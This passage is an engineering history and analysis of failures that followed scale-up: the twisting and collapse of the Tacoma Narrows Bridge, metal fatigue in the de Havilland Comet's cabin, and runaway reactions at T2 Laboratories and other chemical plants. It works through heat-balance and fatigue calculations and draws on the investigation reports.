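Here θ is the angle of twist, θ′ is how fast it is changing and θ″ is its acceleration. The constant ω sets the natural rate of twisting, b is the damping in the structure, and a is the negative damping that the wind supplies, which depends on wind speed. The size of the swings changes over time in proportion to

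e^((a − b)t/2)

Any twist dies away while the wind adds less energy to it than the bridge's damping removes. When the wind is strong enough to add more than the damping removes, the net damping is negative and each swing is larger than the last. Walkers on London's Millennium Bridge cancelled its damping in the same way, but there the effect depended on the number of people instead of the wind speed. Green and Unruh note that wind-tunnel tests made soon after the Tacoma collapse had already found that the net damping changes sign at a critical wind speed.

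Growth of this kind can be fast. A twist that grows by a tenth with each cycle goes from 1 degree to 45 degrees in 40 cycles, or a little over three minutes at the rate at which the Tacoma bridge twisted. In WSDOT's timeline, the twist was small at 10:03 and gigantic by 10:07. Some witnesses remembered the change as almost instantaneous, and such a sudden change has been harder to explain than the growth.

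### Why it was not resonance

Many physics textbooks attribute the collapse to resonance, in which a regular push from outside happens to match an object's natural rate of swinging, as when someone pushes a child on a swing. The usual candidate for the push is the row of vortices that air sheds alternately from the top and bottom of any blunt object, even one that is standing still. Their frequency is

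f = SU / D

where U is the wind speed, D is the depth of the object and S is a number that depends on its shape, about 0.11 for this deck. With a wind of 42 miles per hour (18.8 metres per second) and girders 8 feet (2.44 metres) deep, the deck would have shed vortices at about 0.85 cycles per second, which engineers usually round to 1. It twisted at about 0.2 cycles per second. For the two to match, the wind would have had to drop to about 10 miles per hour.

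Billah and Scanlan, in *Resonance, Tacoma Narrows bridge failure, and undergraduate physics textbooks* (1991), used this mismatch to argue against the textbooks. They described the twisting as self-excited, meaning the deck's own movement produced the forces that increased the twisting. Scanlan, in *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity* (2002), adds that the bridge's H-shaped cross-section, which readily produced vortices at its front edge, and its low stiffness against twisting made this possible.

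The resonance described in textbooks does help explain the earlier bounce, which did not destroy the bridge. The vertical waves on the last morning came at about 0.6 cycles per second, much closer to the rate at which the deck shed vortices. In a simulation, Song, Kim and colleagues (2022, *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*) found that the vortices drove this motion and that it levelled off at a limited size.

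### What started the twist

The federal government appointed Ammann, the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán and the engineer Glenn Woodruff to investigate. Their report of March 1941, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, found that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces designers usually considered, but that wind had caused oscillations that destroyed it, which they blamed on its extraordinary flexibility. They wrote that nobody had realised wind forces known to have wrecked much lighter and shorter bridges would affect a structure of this size. They also concluded that the government agencies had been entirely justified in relying on the consultants' experience and reputation, although the 1938 reviewers had accepted that reputation in place of stress checks they had no time to make. Ammann was not impartial on this point, since he had helped design the Bronx-Whitestone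 Bridge.

The board thought the first part to fail was a metal band at mid-span, which held the north cable to the ties that connected it with the deck. The band's slipping probably started the twisting. This would help explain why a bridge that had not twisted in winds of 50 miles per hour began to twist at 42. Flutter explains why the twisting grew, but by itself it doesn't explain why the twisting had not started earlier.

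Arioli and Gazzola (2015), in *Torsional instability in suspension bridges*, instead attribute the twisting to the structure alone. They modelled the bridge without wind or damping. When the vertical waves in the model were small, the deck stayed level from side to side. Above a certain size, the waves became unstable, and a tiny twist could grow rapidly by drawing on their energy. This threshold depended on the pattern of the waves. The deck had to move 10 metres between its highest and lowest points in one of the simplest patterns, but only 3.8 metres in the ninth pattern and 3.3 metres in the tenth. This would explain why the bridge had survived larger motion on earlier days, when it moved in other patterns.

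The weakness of this account is that other sources report smaller waves on the last morning than the model needs. Arioli and Gazzola put the waves at about 4 metres, which fits their thresholds. But STRUCTURE magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* reports that Farquharson recorded a movement of 3 feet from top to bottom, less than a third of what the model needs. WSDOT's figure of 2 to 5 feet is also too small.

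Song and colleagues tested the two accounts against each other with a simulation that combined a moving airflow with Arioli and Gazzola's equations for the structure. In a wind of 18 metres per second, the simulated deck started at rest, developed vertical waves, and then twisted at 0.19 cycles per second, close to the recorded rate. The twist was growing when the vertical motion held about 0.85 megajoules of energy, roughly a hundredth of the 82 megajoules that Arioli and Gazzola's threshold requires. The twist stopped growing when the researchers removed the wind partway through, and the deck still twisted when they prevented it from moving vertically. The twist grew at a wind speed of 9 metres per second but stayed below 1 degree at 8, which agrees with the critical speed from Larsen's mechanism.

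This is strong evidence that the wind drove the twist. However, the simulation left out the structure's own damping, which would raise the critical speed somewhat, and used air far more viscous than real air to keep the computation manageable. The simulation also does not rule out Arioli and Gazzola's instability in a bridge whose waves are several metres high. A later model, in *Analysis of a nonlinear fish-bone model for suspension bridges with rigid hangers* (2024), adds wind and damping to a nonlinear structure with Tacoma's dimensions. It is still uncertain what set off the change that morning, but the slipped band remains a plausible cause.

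### Wind tunnels after Tacoma

Ammann wrote afterwards that when a structure reaches a new size, "neither theory nor practical experience furnish an adequate guide", and that engineers must accept some failures in order to make progress. The Tacoma failure was avoidable, at least in principle. Farquharson's model had shown the twist before the collapse, and a similar test in 1938 could have shown it before construction began.

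Model tests soon became part of bridge design. From 1942 to 1954, an advisory board of leading engineers studied how wind affects suspension bridges, and the University of Washington tested designs for a replacement at Tacoma. The new bridge, which opened in 1950, has open trusses 33 feet deep, deeper than those Eldridge had proposed. Its deck has slots that let air pass through, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Tacoma Narrows Bridges*. The United States government now requires a wind-tunnel analysis for every bridge built with federal money.

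Engineers also tested bridges that were already standing. In the 1950s a model of a section of the Golden Gate Bridge twisted strongly in the wind tunnel, although the bridge had been open since 1937 without a disaster. Around 1955 its owners added horizontal bracing below the deck. In 2002 Scanlan judged the bridge's stability in a crosswind only marginally acceptable even with this bracing, a small margin that its safety record had not revealed.

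In a typical test, engineers mount a short section of deck on springs, set it moving, and record whether the motion dies away or grows as they raise the wind speed. From the results they calculate flutter derivatives, which describe how strongly the air resists or reinforces each kind of movement. They combine these with the calculated natural motions of the full bridge to find the critical speed. *Flutter stability of twin-box bridge decks* (2024) finds it at the point where the curve of negative damping from the wind crosses the level of the structure's own damping. The procedure grew out of methods aircraft designers used to predict wing flutter. It lets engineers measure how quickly the damping margin shrinks as the wind rises, well before the wind is strong enough to eliminate it.

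Two research teams predicted the response of a 1:100 model of Japan's Akashi Kaikyo Bridge, then the world's longest suspension span, to within 10 percent. But scale models are also validated only over a limited range. A small model in a slow wind tunnel can have a Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in the airflow, thousands of times lower than the real bridge's. Engineers usually assume this matters little for decks with sharp edges, because the air separates from the deck at the edges at any scale. Scanlan called this assumption mostly unverified. Song and colleagues relied on it in their simulation.

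## The de Havilland Comet

The cabin of the de Havilland Comet, the world's first jet airliner, failed in ordinary flight under its normal working load. The danger came from the number of times the cabin had already carried that load, so a test like those that followed Tacoma, which look for a wind speed at which a bridge deck becomes unstable, would not have helped. Two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in January and April 1954. By then the type had flown almost 25,000 hours, and de Havilland believed a test had shown that the cabin would last for far more flights than any Comet had made. The fullest account is the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), from the court led by Lord Cohen.

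### Height and cabin pressure

De Havilland began designing the Comet in 1946. Jet engines would give a worthwhile range and load only above about 35,000 feet, twice the cruising height of other airliners, and only if the structure was very light. Passengers cannot breathe the air at that height, so the cabin had to be sealed and pressurized. At 40,000 feet the Comet kept its cabin at the pressure found at 8,000 feet, which left a difference of 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi) between inside and outside, about 50 percent more than usual.

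The pressure stretches the skin around the cabin as air stretches a balloon. For a thin cylinder the stress is

σ = Pr / t

where P is the pressure difference, r is the radius and t is the thickness of the skin. Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962), in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*, give a radius of about 61.5 inches and a thickness beside the windows of 0.036 inches, a little under a millimetre. The stress then comes to about 14,000 psi, if the frames inside the skin give no help. The alloy broke at about 65,000 psi, so the plain skin had plenty of strength in reserve. But a window interrupts the skin, and the load that would have passed through the opening crowds around its corners. Atkinson and colleagues put the general stress there at two to three times the level elsewhere.

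The skin carried this load once per flight, stretching on the climb and relaxing on the descent. Engineers call this a pressure cycle.

### Metal fatigue

Metal fatigue can break a part under a load that it has already carried safely thousands of times. The damage usually starts at a scratch, a hole or a sharp corner, where the stress is highest. Each loading opens a tiny crack there and lengthens it slightly, until the remaining metal can no longer hold the load and suddenly breaks. A steady load of the same size would not cause fatigue, because the crack grows mainly when the load comes on and off.

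The higher the stress, the fewer the cycles before failure. A rough rule for riveted aluminium structures is

N = C / σ⁴

where N is the number of cycles to failure and C is a constant for the part. By this rule a stress 50 percent higher cuts the life to about a fifth. Steel has a level of stress that it can bear indefinitely, but aluminium alloys generally do not.

Fatigue life also varies widely between parts made to the same drawing, because of small differences in thickness and workmanship. Engineers call this scatter. The experts who advised Cohen expected the strongest of a set of highly stressed cabins to last at least nine times as long as the weakest.

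Fatigue, like the corrosion at Davis-Besse, reduces the safety margin while the record of safe operation grows. Test pilots clear a new aircraft for greater speeds and altitudes in small steps, but those steps cannot reveal a weakness that appears only after a thousand flights to the same altitude.

### De Havilland's pressure tests

British rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent deformation, and to be designed to withstand twice that pressure without breaking. De Havilland designed for two and a half times the working pressure and tested to twice. It built two test sections, 26 and 24 feet long, the front one with typical windows, hatches and a door. The company and the Air Registration Board, which set the technical standards for British airliners, believed that a cabin that survived twice its working pressure undamaged would not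 fail from fatigue in service. De Havilland also put the front section through about 2,000 cycles at slightly more than working pressure, to check that it was sound as a pressure vessel.

Engineers knew by then that gusts could wear out a wing, and de Havilland tested the Comet's wing for this. They began to think that cabins needed similar tests only in the middle of 1952, after the Comet had entered service. In June 1953 the Board proposed a test of 15,000 cycles at more than working pressure. De Havilland then applied the working pressure to its front section about 16,000 more times. By September the section had withstood 18,000 cycles in all, and then its skin cracked from fatigue at the corner of a window.

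De Havilland planned for a life of about 10,000 flights, and in July 1953 no Comet had made more than about 800. The company concluded that the cabin was safe with an ample margin. The crack in the test section was a precursor to the accidents, with the same mechanism and in the same kind of place, but the engineers discounted it because it appeared so late in the test. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* nevertheless says that the accidents had no precursors because the technology was so new.

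### Calcutta, Elba and Naples

A Comet had already broken up in flight on 2 May 1953, exactly a year after the first passenger service. It crashed in a violent storm six minutes after leaving Calcutta, killing all 43 people on board. Within the month, an Indian court of inquiry found that the structure had failed from overload, caused by either severe gusts or the pilot's handling of the controls in the storm. According to the FAA, the court also recommended closer study of the wreckage to find out which part broke first.

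Cohen's court later saw no sufficient reason to doubt this finding, and it remains the official explanation. The physics mostly supports it. The aircraft was climbing to only 7,500 feet, where the air pressure is about 3.6 psi lower than at sea level, so the cabin was under less than half its working pressure. A cabin burst like those of 1954 is therefore unlikely, though fatigue could still have weakened a part that a gust then broke.

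On 10 January 1954 the Comet G-ALYP, which the inquiry called Yoke Peter, broke up near Elba at about 27,000 feet, twenty minutes after leaving Rome. All 35 people on board died. The aircraft had opened the Comet's passenger service in 1952 and had made 1,290 pressurised flights. Two months before the accident, after a door repair, its cabin had passed a test at 11 psi, a third above its working pressure. Such a test shows that no crack is yet long enough to burst the cabin, but not how fast a shorter crack is growing.

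The operator, British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), stopped its Comet passenger flights at once. A committee under Charles Abell, a senior BOAC engineer, considered vibration of the control surfaces, gusts, faulty controls, fatigue, a burst cabin and fire as possible causes. It had the fleet modified against these and thought fire the most likely. Its recommendations on fatigue covered only the wing because, Abell explained, gusts load a wing far more often than pressure loads a cabin. That is true, but fatigue also depends on the size of each load. De Havilland's designers still thought that the 18,000 cycles had removed any doubt about the cabin.

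Lord Brabazon, who chaired the Air Registration Board, told the minister that the modifications covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested". The Air Safety Board, a separate panel of advisers, admitted that nobody had found the cause and that the Calcutta and Elba crashes might have had the same cause. It still recommended returning the Comet to normal service without special restrictions. Flights resumed on 23 March. By then the navy had raised the engines, the centre of the wing and parts of the tail end, but not the front of the cabin or the section of roof where the break had begun.

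Sixteen days later, on 8 April, G-ALYY, or Yoke Yoke, broke up near Naples towards the end of its climb to 35,000 feet. All 21 people on board died. The aircraft had made only 900 pressurised flights, and its cabin had passed the 11 psi test in February. The government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness four days after the crash.

Cohen blamed nobody for the return to service. When the minister allowed it, only one Comet accident lacked an explanation, and no country's practice was to ground a type for that. This is a fair defence of the people involved, but their reasoning was weak because they had guarded against every cause they could think of except fatigue, which they believed a test had excluded. If fatigue was the cause, each new flight brought the fleet closer to another failure. The April crash exposed this weakness, because it happened at much the same point in the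 flight as the first, even though modifications should have removed most of the other suspected causes.

### The tank test

The government gave the investigation to the Royal Aircraft Establishment, its research centre at Farnborough. On 18 April its director, Sir Arnold Hall, decided to test a complete cabin. His staff used G-ALYU, or Yoke Uncle, a Comet that had made 1,230 pressurised flights with BOAC. They put the cabin in a tank, filled both with water, and pumped more water into the cabin to raise the pressure. If they had used air, the burst would have been like the explosion of a 500-pound bomb. Water hardly compresses, so a break releases little energy and leaves the evidence in place.

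Each cycle stood for one flight. Machinery also bent the wings up and down to imitate gusts, and every thousand cycles or so the engineers raised the pressure to 11 psi. After 1,830 cycles in the tank, during one of these higher-pressure tests, the cabin split from the corner of an escape hatch window. Algae from the water had discoloured part of the broken edge, so the crack must have been open for several cycles before the cabin split. Including cycles from before the tank test, Yoke Uncle's total was 3,060. The test left out engine vibration and the loads of take-off and landing, and Percy Walker, who headed the structures department, thought that 3,060 cycles in the test might equal about 2,500 in service.

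The tank was ready by early June, and the cabin had failed by 24 June, according to *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. The failure came less than ten weeks after Hall's decision. The fleet had stood idle for slightly longer than that after Elba, while engineers modified parts that had not failed.

In August an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of Yoke Peter's cabin roof. It held two small windows that covered radio aerials, and the investigators showed that the first break had passed through their corners. Cohen thought the break had probably started at a bolt hole near one corner, where experts found signs of fatigue. Withey (1997), in *Fatigue Failure of the De-Havilland Comet-I*, later estimated that the initial flaw was about a tenth of a millimetre in size.

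Yoke Yoke lay in more than 3,000 feet of water, and the searchers recovered almost none of it. Cohen said only that the same cause was "at least possible". The inference of a shared cause is still strong because the two aircraft failed after similar climbs from the same airport and the test had shown that the cabin was weak.

The counts from these aircraft and from a later test are as follows.

| Cabin | What it had been through | Cycles |
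|---|---|---|
| Test section (1953) | Pressure cycles after loads of up to twice working pressure | 18,000 at failure |
| Yoke Peter | Passenger service | 1,290 at failure |
| Yoke Yoke | Passenger service | 900 when lost, cause not proved |
| Yoke Uncle | 1,230 flights, then pressure and wing loads in the tank | 3,060 at failure |
| G-ALYR (reported 1960) | 747 flights, then pressure alone in a tank | 6,042 when the first crack was about to run |

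Walter Tye, the chief technical officer of the Air Registration Board, accepted that the cabin had burst but doubted that fatigue was the cause. He thought two failures at around 1,000 flights were too unlikely if a typical cabin lasted 3,000. Walker answered that the lives of the three cabins differed by a factor of just over 3, well within the ninefold scatter that engineers expected. Tye had no other cause to offer. The FAA gives the life of a Comet as about 1,000 flights, but that figure describes the two that broke up in the air. Other cabins lasted several times as long.

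### Why the test section lasted so long

Hall's engineers fixed strain gauges, which measure how far metal stretches, beside Yoke Uncle's windows and estimated a stress of 43,000 psi at the edge of the skin. De Havilland had calculated 28,000 psi. Cohen's advisers did not regard these figures as inconsistent, because the company's was an average over two or three inches and the new one was a peak at a single point. The average was still a poor guide to cracking, because cracks start where stress peaks.

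De Havilland objected that the higher figure could not be right, because the test section had survived twice the working pressure. The figure implied a stress of 86,000 psi at that pressure, about 30 percent more than the alloy could bear.

Permanent stretching at double pressure also explains the section's long life. Aluminium alloy is ductile, so above a certain stress it stretches permanently instead of taking much more load. Suppose, for simplicity, that the metal at a window corner can carry no more than 50,000 psi. As the cabin approaches double pressure, the corner reaches that limit and stretches. When the pressure falls, the surrounding skin springs back to its old size and squeezes the stretched metal. The stress there drops by the full 86,000 psi, from 50,000 psi of tension to 36,000 psi of compression. The next cycle at working pressure adds 43,000 psi, which brings the corner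 to only 7,000 psi of tension. The same point in a new aircraft would reach 43,000 psi of tension on every flight.

Real alloys harden as they stretch, so the actual relief was probably smaller. But the test at twice working pressure had still made the section more resistant to fatigue than the aircraft it represented, none of which had been subjected to more than one and a third times working pressure. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's report calls this "at any rate a partial explanation", because nobody could prove it directly.

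The test section was also only part of a cabin, closed by a stiff bulkhead rather near the windows, which could have raised or lowered the stresses around them. The test used a single specimen. With ninefold scatter in fatigue life, one cabin may last 18,000 cycles and another of the same design only 2,000, far short of the planned 10,000 flights.

Robert Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, told the inquiry that he had known the earlier overloads might prolong the section's life, but thought the result was so far above the fleet's actual use that this did not matter. Cohen found this reasonable for the time. However, nobody could know whether even a margin as large as 18,000 against 800 would cover the error in the result, because nobody had measured the stress at the corners or tested a section that had not been overloaded.

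### Two common errors

Engineers knew about metal fatigue before the Comet was built, though popular accounts often blame its crashes on their ignorance of it. Aerossurance traces the first article on fatigue to Wilhelm Albert in 1837, and investigators were linking railway failures to it in the 1840s. British rules already required that a disastrous fatigue failure be extremely unlikely. The Comet's engineers wrongly assumed that a strong enough cabin would automatically be durable, a belief that had not caused trouble at lower pressures.

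The Comet's passenger windows were rectangles with rounded corners of 3-inch radius, not squares, and they were not the sole cause of the crashes. Yoke Peter broke at an aerial window in the roof and Yoke Uncle at an escape hatch, and nobody knows where Yoke Yoke broke. The shape did affect the stress, which was about 20 percent higher at the passenger windows than at the hatches, whose corners had a 4-inch radius, in Atkinson and colleagues' comparison of three fuselages. But every crack in their test began at a rivet hole, where the general stress was perhaps half that at the window's edge, though the hole itself could have tripled it locally. The University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft* shows a later Comet with rounded windows that also cracked at its rivet holes in tests.

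Cohen blamed high general stress around all the openings, which left the cabin vulnerable to any small flaw. De Havilland planned to use thicker skin and redesigned windows.

### New rules, and the accidents they missed

After the inquiry, the Air Registration Board required manufacturers to provide two airframes of each new type, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests. According to the FAA, a revised British rule of July 1956 required repeated loading of a complete pressure cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work".

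The Comet was a safe-life design, meant to serve a set number of flights without significant cracks. From the late 1950s, airliner makers moved to fail-safe designs, in which other parts take over the load if one cracks, giving inspectors time to find the damage. Inspection would have done little to protect the Comet. In Atkinson and colleagues' test, a crack had used about 90 percent of its life by the time it was a quarter of an inch long, and they could see cracks that small only because they knew where to look and had stripped the paint.

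The British rule did not cover American military aircraft. In March and April 1958, four Boeing B-47 bombers crashed because of metal fatigue, two of them after less than 1,300 flying hours. The US Air Force had tested the design only for strength under single loads (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016, *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity*). In 1969 an F-111 fighter-bomber lost a wing after 107 flying hours because of a manufacturing flaw 23 millimetres long. A fatigue test on a sound specimen cannot account for a flaw in another aircraft, and the Air Force afterwards required designers to assume that new structures already contain cracks.

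Regulators did not at first require full-scale tests of fail-safe airliner designs, and later they exempted some new versions of tested types. When Boeing made the 707 heavier, it stiffened the tailplane by replacing much of the aluminium in its top skin with stainless steel, but did not run a full-scale fatigue test on the change. In May 1977 a 707 freighter flown by the British airline Dan-Air lost half of its tailplane just before landing at Lusaka. A full-scale test then reproduced the failure. The tailplane was designed to be fail-safe, but a visual inspection could not find the crack until the upper part of the spar had broken through, and the remaining structure then did not hold long enough for an inspection to catch it.

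On 28 April 1988 an 18-foot section of cabin roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 near Maui. A flight attendant was swept out and died, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*. The aircraft had made 89,680 landings, many after short flights that never reached full cabin pressure. Moisture had got into a badly bonded joint, so the rivets carried load that the glue should have shared. Small cracks grew from many rivet holes in the same row, then joined up. The American accident investigators, the NTSB, mainly blamed the airline's maintenance programme for not detecting the damage (*Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*). A new specimen tested in a tank would not have had the corrosion or the 19 years of exposure to sea air.

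In 2011 the FAA introduced a limit of validity for large airliners, which in effect caps an aircraft's working life. Manufacturers must base the limit on full-scale fatigue tests that show when widespread cracking begins.

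## Runaway reactions in scaled-up chemical plants

Scaling up a chemical reaction often causes trouble because a large vessel loses heat less easily than the small one in which chemists developed the recipe. Many industrial reactions give off heat, and most go faster when they are warmer. If a reaction releases heat faster than the vessel can lose it, the mixture warms and the reaction speeds up, releasing even more heat. Engineers call this a runaway reaction. On 19 December 2007, one destroyed T2 Laboratories, a small chemical company in Jacksonville, Florida, and killed four people. T2 had previously made about 110 batches in the laboratory and 174 in its plant without a disaster.

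### The heat balance

Whether a vessel stays under control depends on two rates. The reaction produces heat at the rate

heat produced = V q(T)

where V is the volume of the mixture and q(T) is the heat that each unit of volume releases per second at temperature T. The cooling system removes heat at the rate

heat removed = UA(T − Tc)

where A is the area of the cooled surface, Tc is the temperature of the coolant, and U measures how readily heat passes through the wall. As *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway*, a leaflet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explains, heat production grows with the volume of the mixture, while heat removal depends on the surface available for cooling.

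Heat removal rises linearly with the temperature difference between the mixture and the coolant, while heat production rises exponentially with the mixture's temperature. ESCIS's *Thermal Process Safety* (1993), a booklet from an expert commission of the Swiss chemical industry, gives the usual increase in heat production as a doubling or tripling for every 10°C.

Suppose a vessel has cooling water at 20°C and loses 2 kilowatts of heat for each degree the mixture is warmer than the water. The reaction would produce 10 kilowatts at 20°C, and its output doubles with every 10°C rise. The table compares this vessel with one of the same shape but twice as large in every dimension, which has eight times the volume and four times the cooled surface.

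| Temperature | Small vessel: produced | Small vessel: removed | Large vessel: produced | Large vessel: removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25°C | 14 kW | 10 kW | 113 kW | 40 kW |
| 30°C | 20 kW | 20 kW | 160 kW | 80 kW |
| 35°C | 28 kW | 30 kW | 226 kW | 120 kW |
| 40°C | 40 kW | 40 kW | 320 kW | 160 kW |
| 50°C | 80 kW | 60 kW | 640 kW | 240 kW |

The mixture in the small vessel settles at 30°C. If it is cooler than that, it warms up, and if something heats it to a temperature below 40°C, the cooling brings it back to 30°C. Above 40°C, the point of no return, it produces more heat than it loses, and the gap widens with every further degree. The *Technical Process Safety Seminar*, a course from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), shows the same two crossing points on a Semenov diagram, a graph of the rates of heat production and heat loss against temperature.

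The large vessel has no crossing points because it produces more heat than it loses at every temperature, so the recipe that was stable in the small vessel runs away from the start. A vessel reaches this state well before its length doubles. If its volume grows by 15 percent, the mixture still settles, at 32°C instead of 30°C, but the point of no return falls from 40°C to 37°C. At about 20 percent the two temperatures meet, and beyond that the mixture never settles. Someone who enlarged the vessel in stages and watched only the settling temperature would see it rise a few degrees before a runaway.

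A runaway starts slowly, then speeds up. Once the mixture produces heat much faster than the cooling removes it, the cooling hardly matters, and by the Swiss booklet's rule each further rise of 10°C takes a half or a third as long as the one before. If the first rise takes an hour and the next takes half an hour, all the later ones together take at most another half hour. The possible temperature rise depends on the energy in the mixture. ESCIS gives 100 kilojoules per kilogram as typical of an intended reaction, enough to heat the mixture by about 50°C. A decomposition, in which molecules break apart, can release 2,000 kilojoules per kilogram, enough for a rise of about 1,000°C.

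The worst accidents tend to involve two reactions. The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016) describes a typical sequence in which the cooling fails, the intended reaction heats the mixture moderately, and the higher temperature starts a decomposition reaction. The vessel can then reach conditions that no successful batch has reached.

### T2 Laboratories

T2 made MCMT, a petrol additive. T2's two owners, a chemist and a chemical engineer, had worked in the chemical industry but never with reactive processes. In 2000 and 2001 the chemist worked out the recipe from old patents and ran about 110 batches in a one-litre glass vessel. T2 then bought a used 2,450-gallon reactor, which held about 9,300 times as much.

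If the two vessels had the same shape, the full-size reactor was 21 times as long in every direction as the laboratory vessel and had 1/21 as much surface area per litre of mixture. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), the laboratory vessel occasionally needed heating but never cooling. The full-size reactor required cooling.

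The laboratory batches also did not reveal a second reaction. In the first step of the recipe, molten sodium reacts with an organic liquid in a solvent, diglyme, and gives off hydrogen and heat. T2 ran this step at about 350°F. Above 390°F, sodium also reacts with the solvent, much more violently, but T2's laboratory tests never went above 380°F. A 1960 patent in the literature T2 based its chemistry on had suggested that such a reaction took place slightly above the normal process temperature.

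After the accident, investigators heated T2's mixture in sealed 116-millilitre cells that lost very little heat. When the sodium began to react with the solvent, the temperature rose at up to 2,340°F per minute and the pressure at up to 32,000 psi per minute, and the cells burst. The cells were about a ninth of the size of T2's laboratory vessel, so small-scale experiments could have revealed the danger. T2's experiments did not reveal it because the vessel lost heat easily and the chemist, who was looking for the best yield, had no reason to overheat the mixture.

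The plant's early batches gave a clearer warning. The first full-size batch, in January 2004, produced unexpected heat in the sodium step, and T2 added cooling there. Batch 5 ran away in the same step, and batch 10 also grew hotter than expected. In Corcoran's terms, batch 5 was a precursor, with the same mechanism as the later explosion. But T2 changed the recipe in each of the first ten batches, so it could not isolate what had gone wrong. After batch 11, the chemical engineer told investors in a memo that the start-up was a success.

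In July 2005, starting with batch 42, T2 made each batch a third larger in the same reactor. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no record of a new analysis, although the larger batch could release more energy and probably changed the cooling and pressure relief the reactor needed. By December 2007, T2 was making three batches a week and had completed 133 at the larger size without an explosion. By the 3/n rule, that record was still consistent with a failure rate as high as 1 in 44, or more than three explosions a year at that pace.

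Those batches showed that the process was safe while the cooling worked. The cooling system sprayed city water into a jacket around the reactor and let it boil away. It had no backup that an operator could quickly turn on, and a single stuck valve or blocked pipe could disable it. T2 did no preventive maintenance on these parts. On 19 December, during batch 175, the operator reported a cooling problem at 1.23 pm. The reactor burst ten minutes later with the force of 1,400 pounds of TNT. The dead included the chemical engineer, who had come back to help. Another 32 people were hurt, most of them at neighbouring businesses. Investigators never established which part had failed, but they ruled out every explanation except insufficient cooling.

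T2 had a good opportunity to prevent the explosion. One of its design consultants had identified the need for a hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through a process and asks what would happen if each condition departed from the plan. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no evidence that T2 did one. Such a study would probably have led the company to test how much heat the reaction could produce and to question the cooling.

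The other opportunity was the reactor's rupture disk, a thin metal plate that bursts at a set pressure and lets the contents escape. T2 sized it for the hydrogen that a normal batch gives off and set it to burst at 400 psi. By the time the pressure reached that level, the violent reaction between sodium and solvent had begun, and investigators calculated that probably no disk of any size could have saved the reactor. A disk of the same size set at 75 psi would probably have burst earlier, during the intended reaction. The liquid would then have boiled off, taking heat and unreacted chemicals with it, and the mixture would not have become hot enough for the violent reaction. But nobody could have chosen the lower setting without knowing about that reaction.

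### Synthron, Morton and Givaudan

A much smaller scale-up than T2's can also upset the heat balance. In January 2006 Synthron, a maker of paint additives in Morganton, North Carolina, received an order 12 percent larger than its standard batch and decided to make it all at once. Workers put almost all the extra monomer, the reactive raw material, into the reactor at the start, although the recipe normally held some monomer back for later. The plant was also short of one solvent, so the mixture was more concentrated. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Runaway Chemical Reaction and Vapor Cloud Explosion* (2007), the reactor held 45 percent more monomer than usual at that stage, and the peak heat output was at least 2.3 times the normal one. The condenser, which cooled the reactor by turning solvent vapour back into liquid, could not remove that much heat. An earlier manager had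 scaled up recipes by raising the batch size until the condenser was nearly flooded. That method stopped only close to the limit, and nobody had recorded the condenser's capacity. Workers had also long closed the reactor's hatch with only 4 of its 18 clamps, which was enough near atmospheric pressure. During the runaway the hatch leaked flammable vapour into the building, and the explosion killed one worker and injured 14.

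Morton International's plant in Paterson, New Jersey, did not examine the risk of a runaway reaction, partly because earlier batches had seemed successful. The company's researchers in England had found that its Yellow 96 dye decomposed when hot, and they added one ingredient in four portions to control the heat. The Paterson plant added everything at the start to reduce workers' exposure to a toxic ingredient. When a hazard review in 1995 asked what would happen in a runaway, the team wrote "Not Applicable", relying on the pilot batches and the apparent success of the plant's own. In 1996 Paterson moved the process from 1,000-gallon to 2,000-gallon kettles and made the batches about 9 percent larger, which left about 10 percent less cooling surface per gallon. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chemical Manufacturing Incident* counts unusually high temperatures in 5 of the 25 batches before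 the change and in 3 of the 6 after it. Six batches are too few to prove that size was responsible, since chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in six. The record is also incomplete, because supervisors treated high temperatures as a matter of product quality and the chart recorder stopped at 150°C. In March 1998 batch 31 reached 180 to 200°C by the operators' account, and the dye begins to decompose at 195°C. The next batch exploded on 8 April and injured nine people.

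The explosion at Givaudan's caramel colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, on 12 November 2024 followed an expansion that added a reactor without increasing vessel size. An explosion had already killed a worker there in 2003. In 2012 the owner at the time, D.D. Williamson, tested the ingredients of the product it thought most hazardous and found that they gave off heat and gas. It fitted larger relief valves to the two reactors that made that product, but did not test its other recipes or find out which ingredient was reacting, and so missed the same hazard in another product. When it installed Reactor 6 in 2021, it copied the relief system of an older reactor that had kept its small valve. The plant had made the colouring involved in the accident, Product 484, since at least 2012, including at least four uneventful batches in Reactor 6 in the month before. Then a vent valve failed shut,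 which stopped steam from carrying heat away. Eighteen minutes later the reactor burst at more than three times its rated pressure, killing two employees. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) traces the heat and gas to the sugar, which can decompose on its own within the reactor's normal operating range. The relief system would have had to be four times larger to prevent the rupture.

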